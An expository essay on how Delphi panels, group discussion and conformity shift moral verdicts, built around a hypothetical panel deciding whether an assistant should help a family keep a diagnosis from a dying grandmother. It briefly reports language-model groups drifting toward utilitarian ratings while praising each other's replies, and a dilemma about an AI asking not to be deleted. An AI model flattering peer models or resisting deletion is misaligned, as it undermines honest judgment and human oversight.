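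Participants changed at most just over one answer in ten. Seeing three reasons on each side instead of one did not, overall, make them more likely to change. The changes did not improve accuracy on balance, and on one question, changes for the worse clearly outnumbered changes for the better. Since everyone saw both a majority that disagreed with them and that majority's reasons, the experiment can't show which influenced the few who changed their answers.

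It does show that people can resist both reasons and the majority, at least when they have to choose between yes and no. Bolger and colleagues note that people on real Delphi panels tend to change their answers much more, and that most panels use scales, which let people move partway. Much of the convergence in published studies may therefore consist of small concessions that would not change any yes-or-no verdicts. On the grandmother panel, moving halfway to the median halved the spread but left the number in favor at seven.

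Panelists may also change their scores because they consider the question from other people's point of view. *Vicarious thinking is a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys* (2020) analyzed the reasons that participants in three surveys gave for changing their scores. Of 2,298 reasons, 482 referred to having had time to reflect and 424 to this kind of vicarious thinking. In 291 of those 424 cases, participants said that seeing others' scores had prompted it.

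Learning only how many others hold a view can prompt a panelist to work out a reason for it herself. If she learns that most others favor helping the family, she may ask what they are worried about, and realize that the relatives will have to live with the grandmother's distress. She has then responded to a reason, although nobody gave her one. But panelists who followed the majority may prefer to explain their change this way. And those who changed their answers because they had time to reflect might have done so without any feedback.

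On this evidence, seeing the majority's position is enough to make panelists' answers converge and sometimes to improve their estimates. Written reasons have a further effect, but its value is uncertain. A narrower spread of answers after a Delphi process is weak evidence that panelists have found a better answer to a moral case.

### How the cut-off and the dropouts make a consensus

Many Delphi studies declare consensus when 70–80% of panelists agree, but they differ on what counts as agreeing. The grandmother panel's twelve second-round ratings were the same in both versions, and how many panelists agreed depends on the definition. It is 58% if agreeing means being on the same side of the neutral point, 67% if it means being within two points of the median, and 92% if it means being within three. An organizer with a 75% cut-off would therefore report consensus under the third definition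 but not under the first two.

Definitions of agreement and cut-offs differ between studies partly because the studies have different purposes. A panel drawing up a long list of topics for later research can accept a doubtful item, while a panel writing a binding rule may want to be sure that few members strongly object. The effect of a cut-off also depends on the size of the panel. With twelve members, cut-offs of 70% and 75% both require nine votes, but 80% requires ten. An organizer who sees a 9–3 result before choosing between 75% and 80% is deciding whether the panel has reached consensus. Organizers therefore need to fix both the definition of agreement and the cut-off in advance.

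Dropout can also bring a panel to a common consensus threshold without anyone changing their mind. *The Delphi method*, a chapter in OTexts' forecasting textbook, warns that more people drop out as the number of rounds grows. If two of the five panelists who opposed helping drop out, a 7–5 split becomes 7–3, or 70% in favor. If three drop out, it becomes 7–2, or 78%.

Dissenters may be more likely to leave than others, because they may have more to write and they see in each summary that they are losing. But people with strong views may also be the most determined to stay, so the organizer has to check who left. A simple way is to recalculate the first-round result using only the people who finished. If their first answers were already split 7–3, the increase in agreement came from people leaving. Organizers should also report the final result with the last known answers of those who left,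 which in this case would still be 7–5.

### A Delphi process that looks for disagreement

Murray Turoff thought consensus was the wrong aim for policy questions. He introduced the policy Delphi in 1969 and first described it in print in 1970. His chapter in *The Delphi Method* (Linstone and Turoff, 1975) defines a policy issue as one for which there are "no experts, only informed advocates and referees". Analysts can estimate a policy's effects, but their estimates seldom settle whether to adopt it. A policy Delphi therefore tries to generate the strongest opposing views and leaves the decision to someone else. Some sponsors even ask for a design that makes consensus less likely.

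Turoff divides the work into six phases, which would run roughly as follows in the grandmother's case. Panelists agree on how to state the issue, list the options, and take initial positions to find out where they disagree. They then give the reasons and assumptions behind their positions, rate one another's reasons, and reconsider the options in light of them. A panelist might propose, for instance, that the assistant help the family find out how much the grandmother wants to know.

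Panelists rate each option separately for desirability and feasibility. A panelist might find this proposal very desirable but doubt that the family would go along with it. According to Turoff, options that are desirable but infeasible, or feasible but undesirable, usually provoke much discussion and may lead people to invent new options. A single scale from 0 to 10 would not distinguish a panelist who dislikes an option from one who thinks it would never work.

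Turoff also wants the organizer to learn whether people disagree because they are unsure about the consequences or because they represent conflicting interests. Reporting the median to both sides does not help resolve a conflict between what the relatives want and what the grandmother may want.

The full sequence would take about five rounds. Most organizers reduce it to three or four by drafting the obvious issues and options themselves and asking for reasons in the first round. As a result, panelists' ideas get less scrutiny than the organizer's. If nobody suggests consulting the grandmother until the second round, the panel may have only one round left to examine the suggestion.

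A policy Delphi suits a moral panel better than the original version if the rule-writer can use a description of the disagreement, but it is less useful to someone who needs a quick yes or no. Researchers also know less about how opinions change in a policy Delphi. Makkonen, Hujala and Uusivuori (2016), in *Policy experts' propensity to change their opinion along Delphi rounds*, regard changes of opinion as key to a successful Delphi process, but note that researchers have paid them little attention outside forecasting.

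### Is disagreement itself a reason to move?

Some philosophers think it is often reasonable to move toward the majority without hearing an argument, though so far this has looked like a flaw in the procedure. In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), David Christensen imagines splitting a restaurant bill with friends. He works out in his head that each person owes $43, but a friend who is just as good at arithmetic gets $45. Christensen thinks he should now be about as confident in $45 as in $43. He can't dismiss the friend's answer merely because it differs from his own, since the friend could dismiss his for the same reason.

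Adam Elga defends a precise form of the conciliatory view in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). On his view, before learning what the other person thinks, you should consider how likely each of you is to be right if you disagree. If the chances are equal, you should give both opinions equal weight when you do disagree. Someone whose judgment is as good as yours is called an epistemic peer.

If all twelve panelists regarded one another as peers and averaged their ratings, each would move to 5.5, the mean of the first answers, and the organizer would gain only the appearance of agreement. Averaging also fits some questions better than others. A panelist who is unsure whether helping is right can sensibly become less confident, but that doesn't mean she should favor a compromise that neither side wants.

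Thomas Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), objects that the conciliatory view can give too little weight to the original evidence. Suppose two peers study the same evidence, which makes a claim 20% likely. One judges it correctly and says 20%, while the other misreads it and says 80%. If they split the difference, both end up at 50%, which gives the correct judgment no more weight than the mistake. Kelly thinks people should consider the disagreement together with the original evidence, so the peer who judged the evidence correctly should move less.

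The peer who made the mistake also thinks she judged correctly, so she will apply Kelly's advice by standing firm. A defender of Kelly can reply that a rule isn't wrong just because someone who has misread the evidence can't follow it. This is a fair reply about what a person ought to believe, but an organizer can't tell which panelists ought to stand firm. Circulating the panelists' reasons, rather than only a median, at least gives them a chance to find the mistake.

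Kelly accepts that a large number of peers who independently reach the same conclusion can outweigh one person's reading of the evidence. In a Delphi process, only the first-round verdicts can be independent. A panelist who sees a 9–3 split in the third round and treats the nine verdicts as independent may be counting the original majority twice.

Peers are also hard to identify on moral questions. Elga discusses two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and many related questions. From Ann's point of view, Beth has been wrong so often on the related questions that Ann has no reason to expect her to be right about abortion. The same may be true of two panelists who disagree about the grandmother, if one has always put families first and the other patients. Elga's argument explains why neither has to move toward the other's view. But it also lets people discount anyone whose moral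 outlook differs from theirs, so conciliation would apply only to disputes between people who already agree about most things.

Even a panelist who has found someone with better moral judgment may be wrong to defer. Alison Hills, in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), describes Eleanor, who wonders whether eating meat is wrong and takes a friend's word that it is. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that it is wrong. But Eleanor doesn't understand why, so she can't explain it to anyone or work out what to think about a slightly different case. David Enoch replies in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) that refusing to defer may put other people at greater risk. If Eleanor's friend is more likely to be right and a mistake would wrong someone, Eleanor makes that wrong more likely by insisting on her own judgment.

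Enoch's argument for deferring is strong when someone has to act and knows whom to trust. A Delphi panelist usually has neither reason to defer, because she won't write the assistant's rule and can't tell from the anonymous summary whose judgment is best. The rule-writer does have to act, and can use the first-round count to give weight to the majority. The rule-writer needs the later rounds to learn what panelists themselves think after considering the reasons.

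## What moves a moral verdict, arguments or the group?

Delphi panelists who see a vote count together with written reasons could be responding to either. To isolate the effect of the count, psychologists have run experiments in which nobody gives a reason. If people change their moral verdicts after learning only what others answered, researchers can attribute the effect of a discussion to its arguments only when the discussion changes verdicts more than the count alone does, or differently.

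### When nobody gives an argument

In the early 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch ran line-judging experiments much like Deutsch and Gerard's, with actors giving the wrong answers. Participants went along with the actors on about a third of the trials, as Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues recount. Most of those who conformed later told Asch that they thought they must have misread the lines, or that they had not wanted to seem out of step. A few seemed unaware that they had given wrong answers.

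Later researchers replaced the lines with moral questions. Kundu and Cummins (2013) had people judge dilemmas either privately or among actors. *Moral conformity in a digital world* (Bocian, Gonidis and Everett, 2024) reports that participants' verdicts in that study moved toward the actors' on both permissible and impermissible actions. Lisciandra and colleagues (2013) also found conformity, but less on moral norms than on social norms and norms of decency. They found none when participants read the actors' answers on a screen and typed their own.

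Bostyn and Roets (2017) found that people conformed to a deontological majority, which refuses to break a moral rule for a better outcome, but not to a consequentialist one, which judges actions by their results. Bocian and colleagues connect this to evidence that consequentialist choices can harm a person's reputation. Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka (2012) found that among people who opposed torture, those with stronger moral convictions were better at resisting a majority that supported it. So on the grandmother panel, the members with the weakest convictions are the most likely to give way, even if other members have weaker reasons.

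Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues tested whether a group on a screen has the same effect as one in the room. Some of their 120 participants judged dilemmas alone on a video call with the experimenter. Others joined a call with four actors posing as participants and always answered after them. On eight dilemmas, the actors all gave the answer that most people had rejected in earlier studies.

On all eight dilemmas, more people gave the actors' answer after hearing it than when they answered alone. The difference averaged 14 percentage points and was statistically significant on four dilemmas. Nobody who answered alone approved of killing a healthy man to give his organs to five patients, but 15% did after hearing four others approve. The actors moved people about as much toward the answers the paper classes as utilitarian, which favor the greatest overall good, as toward the deontological ones,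 so the asymmetry that Bostyn and Roets found did not recur.

On three further dilemmas, the actors disagreed with one another, and participants answered almost exactly as people did when alone. This is somewhat reassuring for a panel split 7–5, since a divided group may exert much less pressure than a unanimous one. But these were easy cases, on which at least 90% of the people who answered alone agreed, so participants were unlikely to change their answers anyway.

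Bocian and colleagues found a larger effect, though some of the verdicts would probably have changed on a retest anyway. They asked 103 students in Poland to decide at home whether people in 20 short stories were mainly good or mainly bad. In one story, a woman gets a job only because her father is a close friend of the boss. Two weeks later, each student answered again in a room with three actors who always contradicted the student's first verdict. Students changed 43% of their verdicts. They changed fewer when the person in the story had harmed someone (32%) than when the person had been unfair (52%).

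The actors always took the opposite side, so a student who would have changed her mind anyway counts as having conformed. No comparison group answered twice without actors. The researchers also chose stories that people find only moderately wrong, and verdicts on such cases may well be unstable.

A second study, with 138 students in Britain, gives a rough idea of how much this matters. It replaced the actors with virtual-reality avatars. Students changed 30% of their verdicts when they believed that people controlled the avatars and 26% when they believed that AI did, a difference not statistically significant. If verdicts drift equally in both countries, drift can account for at most 26 of the 43 points in the first study, which leaves at least 17 for the effect of having real people in the room.

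Neither team asked participants for another private verdict after the group session, so nobody knows how many had come to believe what they said in it. Whether group pressure can lastingly change moral beliefs is still an open question, according to a project description from NCN, Poland's national science funder.

Reasons seem to add to the group's influence. Kelly and colleagues (2017) found that peers' opinions on moral questions had more influence when they came with rational justifications.

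### Two minutes of talk in groups of three

The team that had asked a Buenos Aires audience about the height of the Eiffel Tower also put moral questions to 3,288 people at an event in Buenos Aires and 582 at one in Vancouver (Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues, 2019, *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*). Participants first rated alone how acceptable an action was, from 0 to 10, and how confident they felt. In one case, parents hiding from soldiers smother their crying baby to save the rest of the family. In another, a couple ends a pregnancy at 20 weeks. In a third, researchers delete an AI program that has asked them not to.

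Groups of three then discussed each case for up to two minutes. They could write down a shared rating, or an X if they failed to agree, and the speakers told them that neither outcome had any advantage. Finally, the Buenos Aires audience rated the cases again in private.

These were hard cases, and between 34% and 56% of people, depending on the case, gave a rating of 0 or 10. Yet about 73% of the second private ratings in Buenos Aires came from people whose group of three had found a number they could all accept.

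Groups agreed more often when the members with the highest and lowest ratings were unsure of themselves and the member in between was confident. In the abortion case, 29% of the people who gave a rating of 5 put their confidence at 8 or above, so confident moderates are not rare. The middle member's first rating also had the most weight in the group's rating, especially if that member was confident. Navajas and colleagues conclude that the middle member mediates between the other two.

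The researchers considered a rival explanation, that two like-minded members simply overrule the third. If so, a lopsided group with ratings of 0, 9 and 10 should agree more easily than an evenly spaced one with 0, 5 and 10. Evenly spaced groups agreed somewhat more often. Part of this difference may be drift, because evenly spaced trios also converged slightly more when the researchers assembled artificial trios from people who had rated the cases twice without talking to anyone.

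Nobody recorded the conversations, so it is unclear what the mediators did. A confident moderate might persuade the members on either side with arguments, or might just propose the number that requires the smallest concession from each. On the grandmother panel, the member who gave a 6 could get the members who gave a 2 and a 10 to agree either way, but only the arguments would help a rule-writer with the next family's case.

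The discussions changed private ratings much more than retesting alone did. In a control experiment, 98 students rated the same cases twice, with a quiz about city populations in between. Only 12.8% of extreme ratings changed, compared with 45.5% after a discussion.

The private ratings also provide weak evidence of persuasion. In groups that agreed, the second rating of the member at one extreme depended partly on the first rating of the member at the other extreme. This did not happen in groups that failed to agree or in the artificial trios. But members of the groups that agreed had just written down a shared number, which already reflected both extremes. Repeating that number in private would produce the same pattern.

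A group's average private rating moved away from the midpoint of the scale (polarization) in 41.1% of debates and toward it in 42.5%. Moves toward the midpoint were larger, averaging 1.49 points against 1.11, so the net movement across all debates was about 0.2 points toward the midpoint. The control students, who did not talk, moved a similar amount in the same direction, by 0.27 points if they had started below 5 and 0.15 if they had started above it. Discussion may therefore have had little to do with the net moderation, although it made many individuals change their ratings.

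Among groups that agreed, lopsided ones were less likely to become moderate than evenly spaced ones. In the group with ratings of 0, 9 and 10, the average is 6.3 but the middle member gave a 9, so following the middle member takes the group further from the midpoint than averaging would.

The audience as a whole did not converge either. On three of the four cases, private ratings were more spread out after the discussions than before. For the abortion case, the standard deviation of private ratings rose from 3.9 to 4.2, while that of the ratings groups agreed on was 3.5. Group ratings vary less because each combines three people's views and groups that wrote an X are excluded. But an organizer who published only the group ratings would report convergence even though private ratings had moved further apart. People also became more confident, even in groups that failed to agree.

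### When a group's verdict is not its members' verdict

A group that has to give one answer may choose one that its members don't hold in private. *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups* (Keshmirian, 2021) describes two experiments that Keshmirian also published with Deroy and Bahrami in a 2022 journal article. Groups of four or five people judged whether choices in dilemmas were morally acceptable, first privately, then together, then privately again. In one dilemma, a journalist finds evidence that a foreign government ordered a murder, but stays silent because the story would end a trade deal worth 10,000 jobs.

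Groups that talked face to face or online gave more utilitarian verdicts than their members had given alone. The effect disappeared when the members answered privately again. Keshmirian sees this as normative conformity, meaning that members went along with the group without changing their own views.

Keshmirian suggests that groups were more utilitarian because being with others reduces the stress of approving a broken rule. In the online experiment, anxiety fell during the discussion and stayed lower afterward, when people answered alone again. The utilitarian shift had disappeared by then, so lower anxiety can't be the whole explanation. Shared responsibility would fit the pattern better, because it ends when each member has to answer alone.

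Other experiments have found the same utilitarian shift in groups. *Adolescents Are More Utilitarian Than Adults in Group Moral Decision‐Making* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Curşeu and colleagues in which 67 groups, totaling 221 students, were more utilitarian than their average member on ten dilemmas.

A group that accepts a sacrifice may care more about the lives it saves, care less about the rule it breaks, or feel less reluctant to act. An ordinary dilemma can't distinguish these, because all three lead to the same verdict. *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* (Rokosz, Białek and colleagues, 2025) separates them with the CNI model, named for consequences, norms and inaction. The model uses several versions of each dilemma, which vary whether acting leads to the better or worse outcome and whether moral norms forbid or support it. People who care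 about outcomes change their verdicts when the outcomes change, people who care about norms change theirs when the norms change, and people who dislike acting refuse to act in every version.

Groups were more sensitive to consequences than individuals, but no less sensitive to norms and no more willing to act in general. This counts against the stress account, which implies that groups mind breaking rules less. It is also the closest this literature comes to evidence that verdicts depend on the quality of the arguments, since the groups responded more to a morally relevant feature of the case. Following the majority could make a group more sensitive to whatever most members already cared about, but we would then expect it to make the group more sensitive to norms as well. None of these dilemma studies varied the quality of the arguments to test its effect directly.

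Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, ran a similar comparison on six language models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, both now well behind the best models. Each model rated dilemmas alone and then in groups of two or three copies of itself, over six rounds of discussion. On dilemmas about harming someone directly, every model's ratings were more utilitarian in groups than alone, though GPT-4.1's rose significantly only in groups of three. On dilemmas about indirect harm, group ratings did not differ significantly from solo ratings. In a sample discussion about a parent forced to choose which child will die, the ratings rose from 2 to 5 out of 7, and most replies opened by praising the previous one. The reasons for the shift varied between models, and for most models they differed from those Rokosz and colleagues found in people. A group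 of models could therefore match a human panel's verdicts on some dilemmas but not on others.

### Agreeing on the least that everyone can accept

Germar's *Compromising on Moral Issues* suggests that groups compromise when they have to agree, rather than becoming more utilitarian. In two preregistered studies from 2025, participants judged ten dilemmas alone, then in groups, then alone again. They rated the utilitarian and the deontological option separately, on whether each was acceptable and whether each was required. Groups tended to find both options more acceptable but less strongly required, which is the least that members on opposite sides can agree on. Germar found evidence against a utilitarian shift, which would have raised support for the utilitarian option and lowered support for the deontological one.

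This might explain some of the utilitarian shift in other studies. Suppose the grandmother panel compromises by saying that the assistant may help the family but may also refuse. An organizer would see a shift toward the family if they asked only whether helping was acceptable, and toward the grandmother if they asked only whether refusing was acceptable. Keshmirian's participants judged whether the utilitarian choice was acceptable, so such a compromise would have looked like a move toward utilitarianism. Compromise would not explain why Rokosz and colleagues found greater sensitivity to consequences in particular.

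A compromise that permits both options also leaves the rule-writer to decide what the assistant should do when the family asks, because the verdict is compatible with any rule.

Germar's groups also moved toward the opinion most of their members already held, and the group verdict changed what members said when they answered alone again. This lasting change conflicts with Keshmirian's finding. It suggests that members were not just being polite, though they could still have been deferring to the majority. Germar's conference abstract gives no effect sizes and no comparison with people who answered twice without a discussion, so the size of the lasting change is uncertain.

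### Groups that became less willing to sacrifice someone

In two studies from East Asia, participants gave fewer utilitarian verdicts after discussion. Jiang and colleagues recruited 84 adolescents and 99 young adults in China, in groups of three friends of the same age and sex. The study used two dilemmas about a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone intervenes. In one, pulling a lever would divert the trolley onto a track where it would kill one person. In the other, the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Participants first decided alone, then talked online with their group until they all agreed, which usually took less than five minutes.

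The table compares the groups' decisions with how often they would have acted if the majority in each had always prevailed. This benchmark assumes that the groups were random. Friends probably agree more than strangers, which would bring the benchmark closer to the individual figures.

| Participants and dilemma | Chose to act when alone | Would act if majorities always prevailed | Acted in groups |
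|---|---|---|---|
| Adolescents, lever | 77% | 87% | 85% |
| Adolescents, footbridge | 55% | 57% | 61% |
| Adults, lever | 45% | 43% | 35% |
| Adults, footbridge | 24% | 15% | 3% |

The adolescents' groups did about what their majorities would have done. Adults' support for pulling the lever fell, but the fall was not statistically significant, and the majority could account for a small part of it. On the footbridge dilemma, however, something besides the number of people on each side seems to have moved the adults. Only one of their 33 groups chose to push the man, whereas majority rule would have produced about five. During the discussion, 22 adults switched away from pushing and one switched to it.

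When the adult groups explained why they would not push, they blamed the five people for being on the track in 35% of their reasons, cited legal trouble in 22%, and appealed to a moral principle, such as not harming others, in only 4%. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the groups blamed the five to rationalize a decision that suited the group. The groups did exchange reasons, but many were about protecting themselves. An AI developer who saw only the 3% might conclude that the adults had come to firmly object to using a person as a means.

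The study had no private revote, but participants rated how moral their decisions were on a scale from 1 to 7. Adults who switched from pushing the man to not pushing him rated the group's decision 1.6 points more moral than their own earlier one, so many of them had probably come to agree with it. Those who switched to pulling the lever in the lever dilemma rated the group's decision 1.8 points less moral than their own, which suggests they were only going along with their friends.

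Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022), in *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, gave the lever dilemma to 119 female students in Japan three times. With five seconds to decide, 52.9% favored pulling the lever. This fell to 43.7% when they answered again with no time limit. The students then exchanged views in groups of three or four for about five minutes, without having to agree, and support fell to 37.0% when they answered again on their own.

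Support for pulling the lever fell by 9 points before anyone spoke and by only 7 more after the discussion. Pressure to reach a joint verdict can't explain the second drop, because students answered individually and the groups didn't have to agree. But every student went through the stages in the same order, and no comparison group answered a third time without talking. The discussion may have changed some minds, or further reflection may have continued the earlier trend. Most students already opposed pulling the lever by the second answer, so the last change also moved toward the majority view.

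As in China, responsibility seemed to matter. Students who agreed more with statements such as "I do not want to be responsible for victimizing one person" were less likely to favor pulling the lever. Agreement with statements about dignity and rights had no consistent effect. Reluctance to take responsibility was also stronger after the discussion than at the start.

### Why the direction of change differs

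The simplest explanation is that groups tend to exaggerate whatever their members already lean toward. Germar observed this directly. In all four rows of the table from China, groups ended up further from an even split than individuals, whether the individuals had mostly favored acting or mostly opposed it. If so, groups in Keshmirian's experiments may have become more utilitarian simply because more of their members leaned that way. But this explanation can't account for why only one adult group in China was willing to push the man, and it doesn't predict the specific change that Rokosz and colleagues found.

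The wording of the question probably matters too. Keshmirian's participants judged whether someone else's choice was acceptable, while those in China said what they would do themselves. Jiang and colleagues suggest that people who imagine themselves at the lever think of the personal consequences, and that a group can think of more of these than one person can. On this view, the same panel could become more utilitarian when it judges the journalist and less so when its members imagine holding the evidence themselves.

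Culture may contribute. Hashimoto and colleagues argue that in Japan, where changing social circles is harder, avoiding a bad reputation matters more than earning a good one. Pulling a lever can attract blame that doing nothing may avoid. But discussion did not make Jiang's adolescents less willing to act, and they lived in the same country as the adults. Culture alone can't explain that difference, although the adults may have had more time to learn what others would blame them for.

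The decision rule is a weaker explanation for the direction in which groups move, because Keshmirian and Jiang both asked for a joint verdict and their groups moved opposite ways. The rule may help explain which changes last, since people who yield so that the group can finish have no reason to keep yielding once they are alone. But Germar's participants also gave group verdicts, and the changes in their private verdicts lasted.

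All of these studies had people answer alone before they talked, so second thoughts could look like an effect of the group. Keshmirian's design handles this best, because a steady trend can't explain a group verdict that differs in the same direction from the private verdicts before and after it. Jiang and colleagues had no final private stage, so the adults might have turned against pushing the man even without discussion, just by thinking about it again, as the Japanese students turned against pulling the lever before their discussion.

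The choice between acting and doing nothing will probably affect the grandmother panel as well. Refusing to help the family looks like doing nothing, so members who worry about blame may find it easier to agree on refusing. The family would then have to decide what to write to the grandmother without any advice from the panel.

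## When does discussion make a panel more extreme?

Germar's groups moved toward the opinion that most of their members already held. Psychologists call this group polarization, meaning that a group's average view after discussion lies further in the direction it already leaned. In everyday speech, polarization means two camps moving apart, but a group can polarize in this sense while its members come to agree. If three panelists rate helping the grandmother's family at 6, 7 and 8, and all say 9 after talking, the panel has polarized even though its members now agree.

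### From risky shifts to a "law"

Until the 1960s, people commonly assumed that a committee would compromise and avoid risks. *The Law of Group Polarization* (Sunstein, 1999) recounts how James Stoner found the opposite in 1961. Stoner gave male management students twelve problems about risk. In one, a person with a secure lifetime job could join a new company, and the students chose the lowest probability of the company succeeding that would justify the move. They answered alone, agreed on an answer as a group, and then answered again in private. In 12 of 13 groups, the agreed answers were riskier than the median member's first answers. In the final private answers, 39% moved toward risk, 16% moved toward caution and 45% did not change. Some students might have changed their answers without any discussion, but that doesn't explain why so many more moved toward risk than toward caution.

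Other problems reliably made groups more cautious, such as whether to get married or whether to board a plane with severe abdominal pain. Researchers who went back to Stoner's data also found that groups had shifted most on problems where members strongly favored risk from the start. Discussion seemed to push groups further in the direction they already leaned.

Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni extended the finding from risk to political attitudes in 1969. After discussion, their French participants were more critical of the United States and its motives for giving economic aid. According to an overview by the reference publisher EBSCO, they found that polarization was likely when the subject mattered personally to the group's members, as moral cases often do.

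Sunstein, a legal scholar, published the final version of his article in 2002. His "law" is a statistical regularity with exceptions.

An extreme verdict can be correct. If helping the family is right, a panel that moves from 7 to 9 has improved. But Sunstein asks why anyone should expect improvement if discussion just pushes groups further in the direction they already leaned. A panel that began at 3 might have moved to 1 after an equally thoughtful conversation.

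### A lopsided stock of arguments

Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur attributed polarization to the arguments group members hear. Someone who leans toward helping the family has usually thought of some of the reasons for helping, but not all. In a group that leans the same way, the members together know more arguments for helping than against it. When they talk, each hears new arguments, and most of these support the side they already favored.

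Suppose that three panelists give every argument equal weight. Each starts from 5, adds a point for every argument they know for helping, and subtracts a point for every argument they know against. At first, each knows two arguments for helping and one against, so all three give a 6. They then tell one another everything they know. The result depends on how much their knowledge overlaps:

| What the panelists know at first | Arguments each knows after talking | Rating before | Rating after |
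|---|---|---|---|
| All know the same arguments | 2 for, 1 against | 6 | 6 |
| All know different arguments | 6 for, 3 against | 6 | 8 |
| Different arguments for, the same one against | 6 for, 1 against | 6 | 10 |

The shift from 6 to 8 occurs only if panelists add arguments up. A panelist who went by the proportion of arguments on each side would not move, because two thirds of the arguments favor helping before and after discussion. She would still move in the last case, where the proportion in favor rises from 67% to 86%.

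Each panelist in this example responds only to arguments, not to pressure to follow the majority or be liked, and the change would still show up in a private revote. The group's conclusion can still be biased, because its members' initial leanings determine which arguments come up. A panelist could try to correct for this by asking what an opponent would have added, but that is hard if she has never heard the opponent's case.

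### Staying ahead of the group

The other main explanation is social comparison. People want to see themselves, and to be seen, as holding an admirable position, and they judge this by comparing themselves with the group. Suppose four panelists admire compassion toward families, and each wants to be slightly more compassionate than average. Each expects the others to average 5, so each gives a 6. When they learn that everyone gave a 6, none of them is above average, so each moves to 7, whereas conformity would have kept them all at 6.

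By this logic, they would move again when they saw the 7s. Sunstein suggests a group that meets repeatedly could end up well past where any member began, but he knew of no experiment that had tested this.

Teger and Pruitt found in 1967 that seeing others' positions without discussing them shifted people toward risk about half as much as discussion did. Sunstein cautions that such a shift doesn't prove that people care how they compare with others, since they may treat others' positions as evidence about the right answer. They might also work out for themselves why others hold those positions, as some Delphi panelists reported doing.

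Talking can also strengthen people's views without giving them any new information. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) attribute part of the polarization in group discussions to people repeating their own views. Heath and Gonzalez (1997) found that interaction made people more confident in their decisions without making the decisions better. Sunstein notes that greater confidence may lead people to take more extreme positions.

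Psychologists argued for years about which mechanism mattered more. Sanders and Baron held in 1977 that social comparison motivates people to shift their views and that arguments make the shift easier. Burnstein and Vinokur replied in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* that arguments were enough to explain polarization. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 meta-analysis concluded that both mechanisms contribute and that arguments tend to have the larger effect. Macmillan's *Group Decision Making*, a textbook chapter, also describes both theories as having held up over time. If Isenberg is right, much of group polarization comes from people responding to arguments, so an organizer can't prevent it just by protecting panelists from social pressure.

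### What happens when the panel is evenly split

In *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* (1978), Vinokur and Burnstein tested both theories on groups that resemble a split panel, with two opposing camps of similar size. If people mainly try to stay ahead of others on their own side, each camp should become more extreme and the gap between them should grow. The gap should shrink if people respond to arguments, because each camp would hear ones it had missed. In two experiments with 455 students, the gap shrank greatly. Some ordinary group polarization also occurred, but it was small by comparison.

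As Sunstein describes the study, each group had three members on each side. The two sides converged most on obscure facts, such as the US population in 1900, and least on well-known public questions, such as capital punishment. The arguments theory can explain this, because most people have already heard the main arguments about capital punishment.

These results don't rule out social influence. Panelists might compare themselves with the whole group instead of their own camp, in which case conformity would also narrow the gap. People may also move less on capital punishment because they feel more strongly about it. Still, a panel split 7–5 seems less likely to polarize than one that leans 10–2. The grandmother's panelists have probably heard fewer arguments about AI assistants and family secrets than about capital punishment, so they may have more to learn from one another.

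They may lose this advantage if the organizer divides them into smaller groups at random. A group of four drawn from the seven panelists who favor helping and the five who oppose it will split 2–2 only 42% of the time. It will split 3–1 about half the time and contain only one side 8% of the time. An organizer who has polled the panel first can do better by forming two groups split 2–2 and one split 3–1.

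### Two cities and 500 juries

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes an experiment in which 63 Colorado citizens discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Each group was made up of people from the same city, either Boulder, which is mostly liberal, or Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. Participants recorded their views anonymously before and after the discussion. The people from Boulder became more liberal on all three issues and those from Colorado Springs became more conservative, which widened the gap between the cities. Views within the groups also became more alike.

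Retest change is unlikely to explain this, since the students who rated Navajas's moral cases twice without talking moved slightly toward the midpoint. But the study was small, and because its 63 participants talked in groups, they provide far fewer than 63 independent observations. It also can't show whether new arguments or social comparison caused the change.

Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000), in *Deliberating about Dollars*, assembled more than 3,000 people eligible for jury service into over 500 mock juries. Jurors decided how severely to punish a company for reckless behavior, first alone and then together. When they used a rating scale with fixed ends, discussion raised high ratings and lowered low ones, which is the usual pattern of polarization.

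When jurors chose an amount of money, discussion tended to push awards up, whether the initial amounts were high or low. Juries that awarded anything generally awarded more than their median member had wanted beforehand. According to Sunstein, they often awarded at least as much as their most severe member had wanted. Discussion also made awards less predictable, so a company's penalty depended even more on which jury it got.

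Sunstein and colleagues attribute the increase to a "rhetorical asymmetry" that makes it easier to argue for a higher award than for a lower one. A juror can say that the company needs to get the message, but it is harder to find an equally stirring reason for a smaller sum. Most University of Chicago law students in a follow-up experiment agreed that higher awards were easier to argue for. Unlike an imbalance in the group's pool of arguments, this asymmetry does not depend on which way the group initially leans.

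In moral cases, too, one side may be easier to argue. On the grandmother panel, "you don't lie to a dying woman" takes a few seconds to say, while a panelist who favors helping may need several minutes to explain why the family's request deserves respect. If so, discussion could shift the panel toward refusal even though it began 7–5 in favor of helping. An organizer could check for this by asking people outside the panel which side they would find easier to argue.

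### Groups that became more moderate

Discussion often does not polarize a group. Navajas's groups of three moved toward the midpoint about as often as away from it. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 review of eighty papers by Caluwaerts and colleagues. The review found about as many papers reporting that deliberation increased polarization as reporting that it reduced it.

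Discussion could still have an effect. If it polarizes some kinds of groups and moderates others, a review that covers both will find mixed results. A count of papers also doesn't show how large the effects were. Researchers measure polarization in different ways, too, and Goyal and colleagues point to a paper with nine definitions of it. The three panelists who moved from 6, 7 and 8 to 9 would count as more polarized by their distance from the midpoint, but less polarized by the spread of their ratings.

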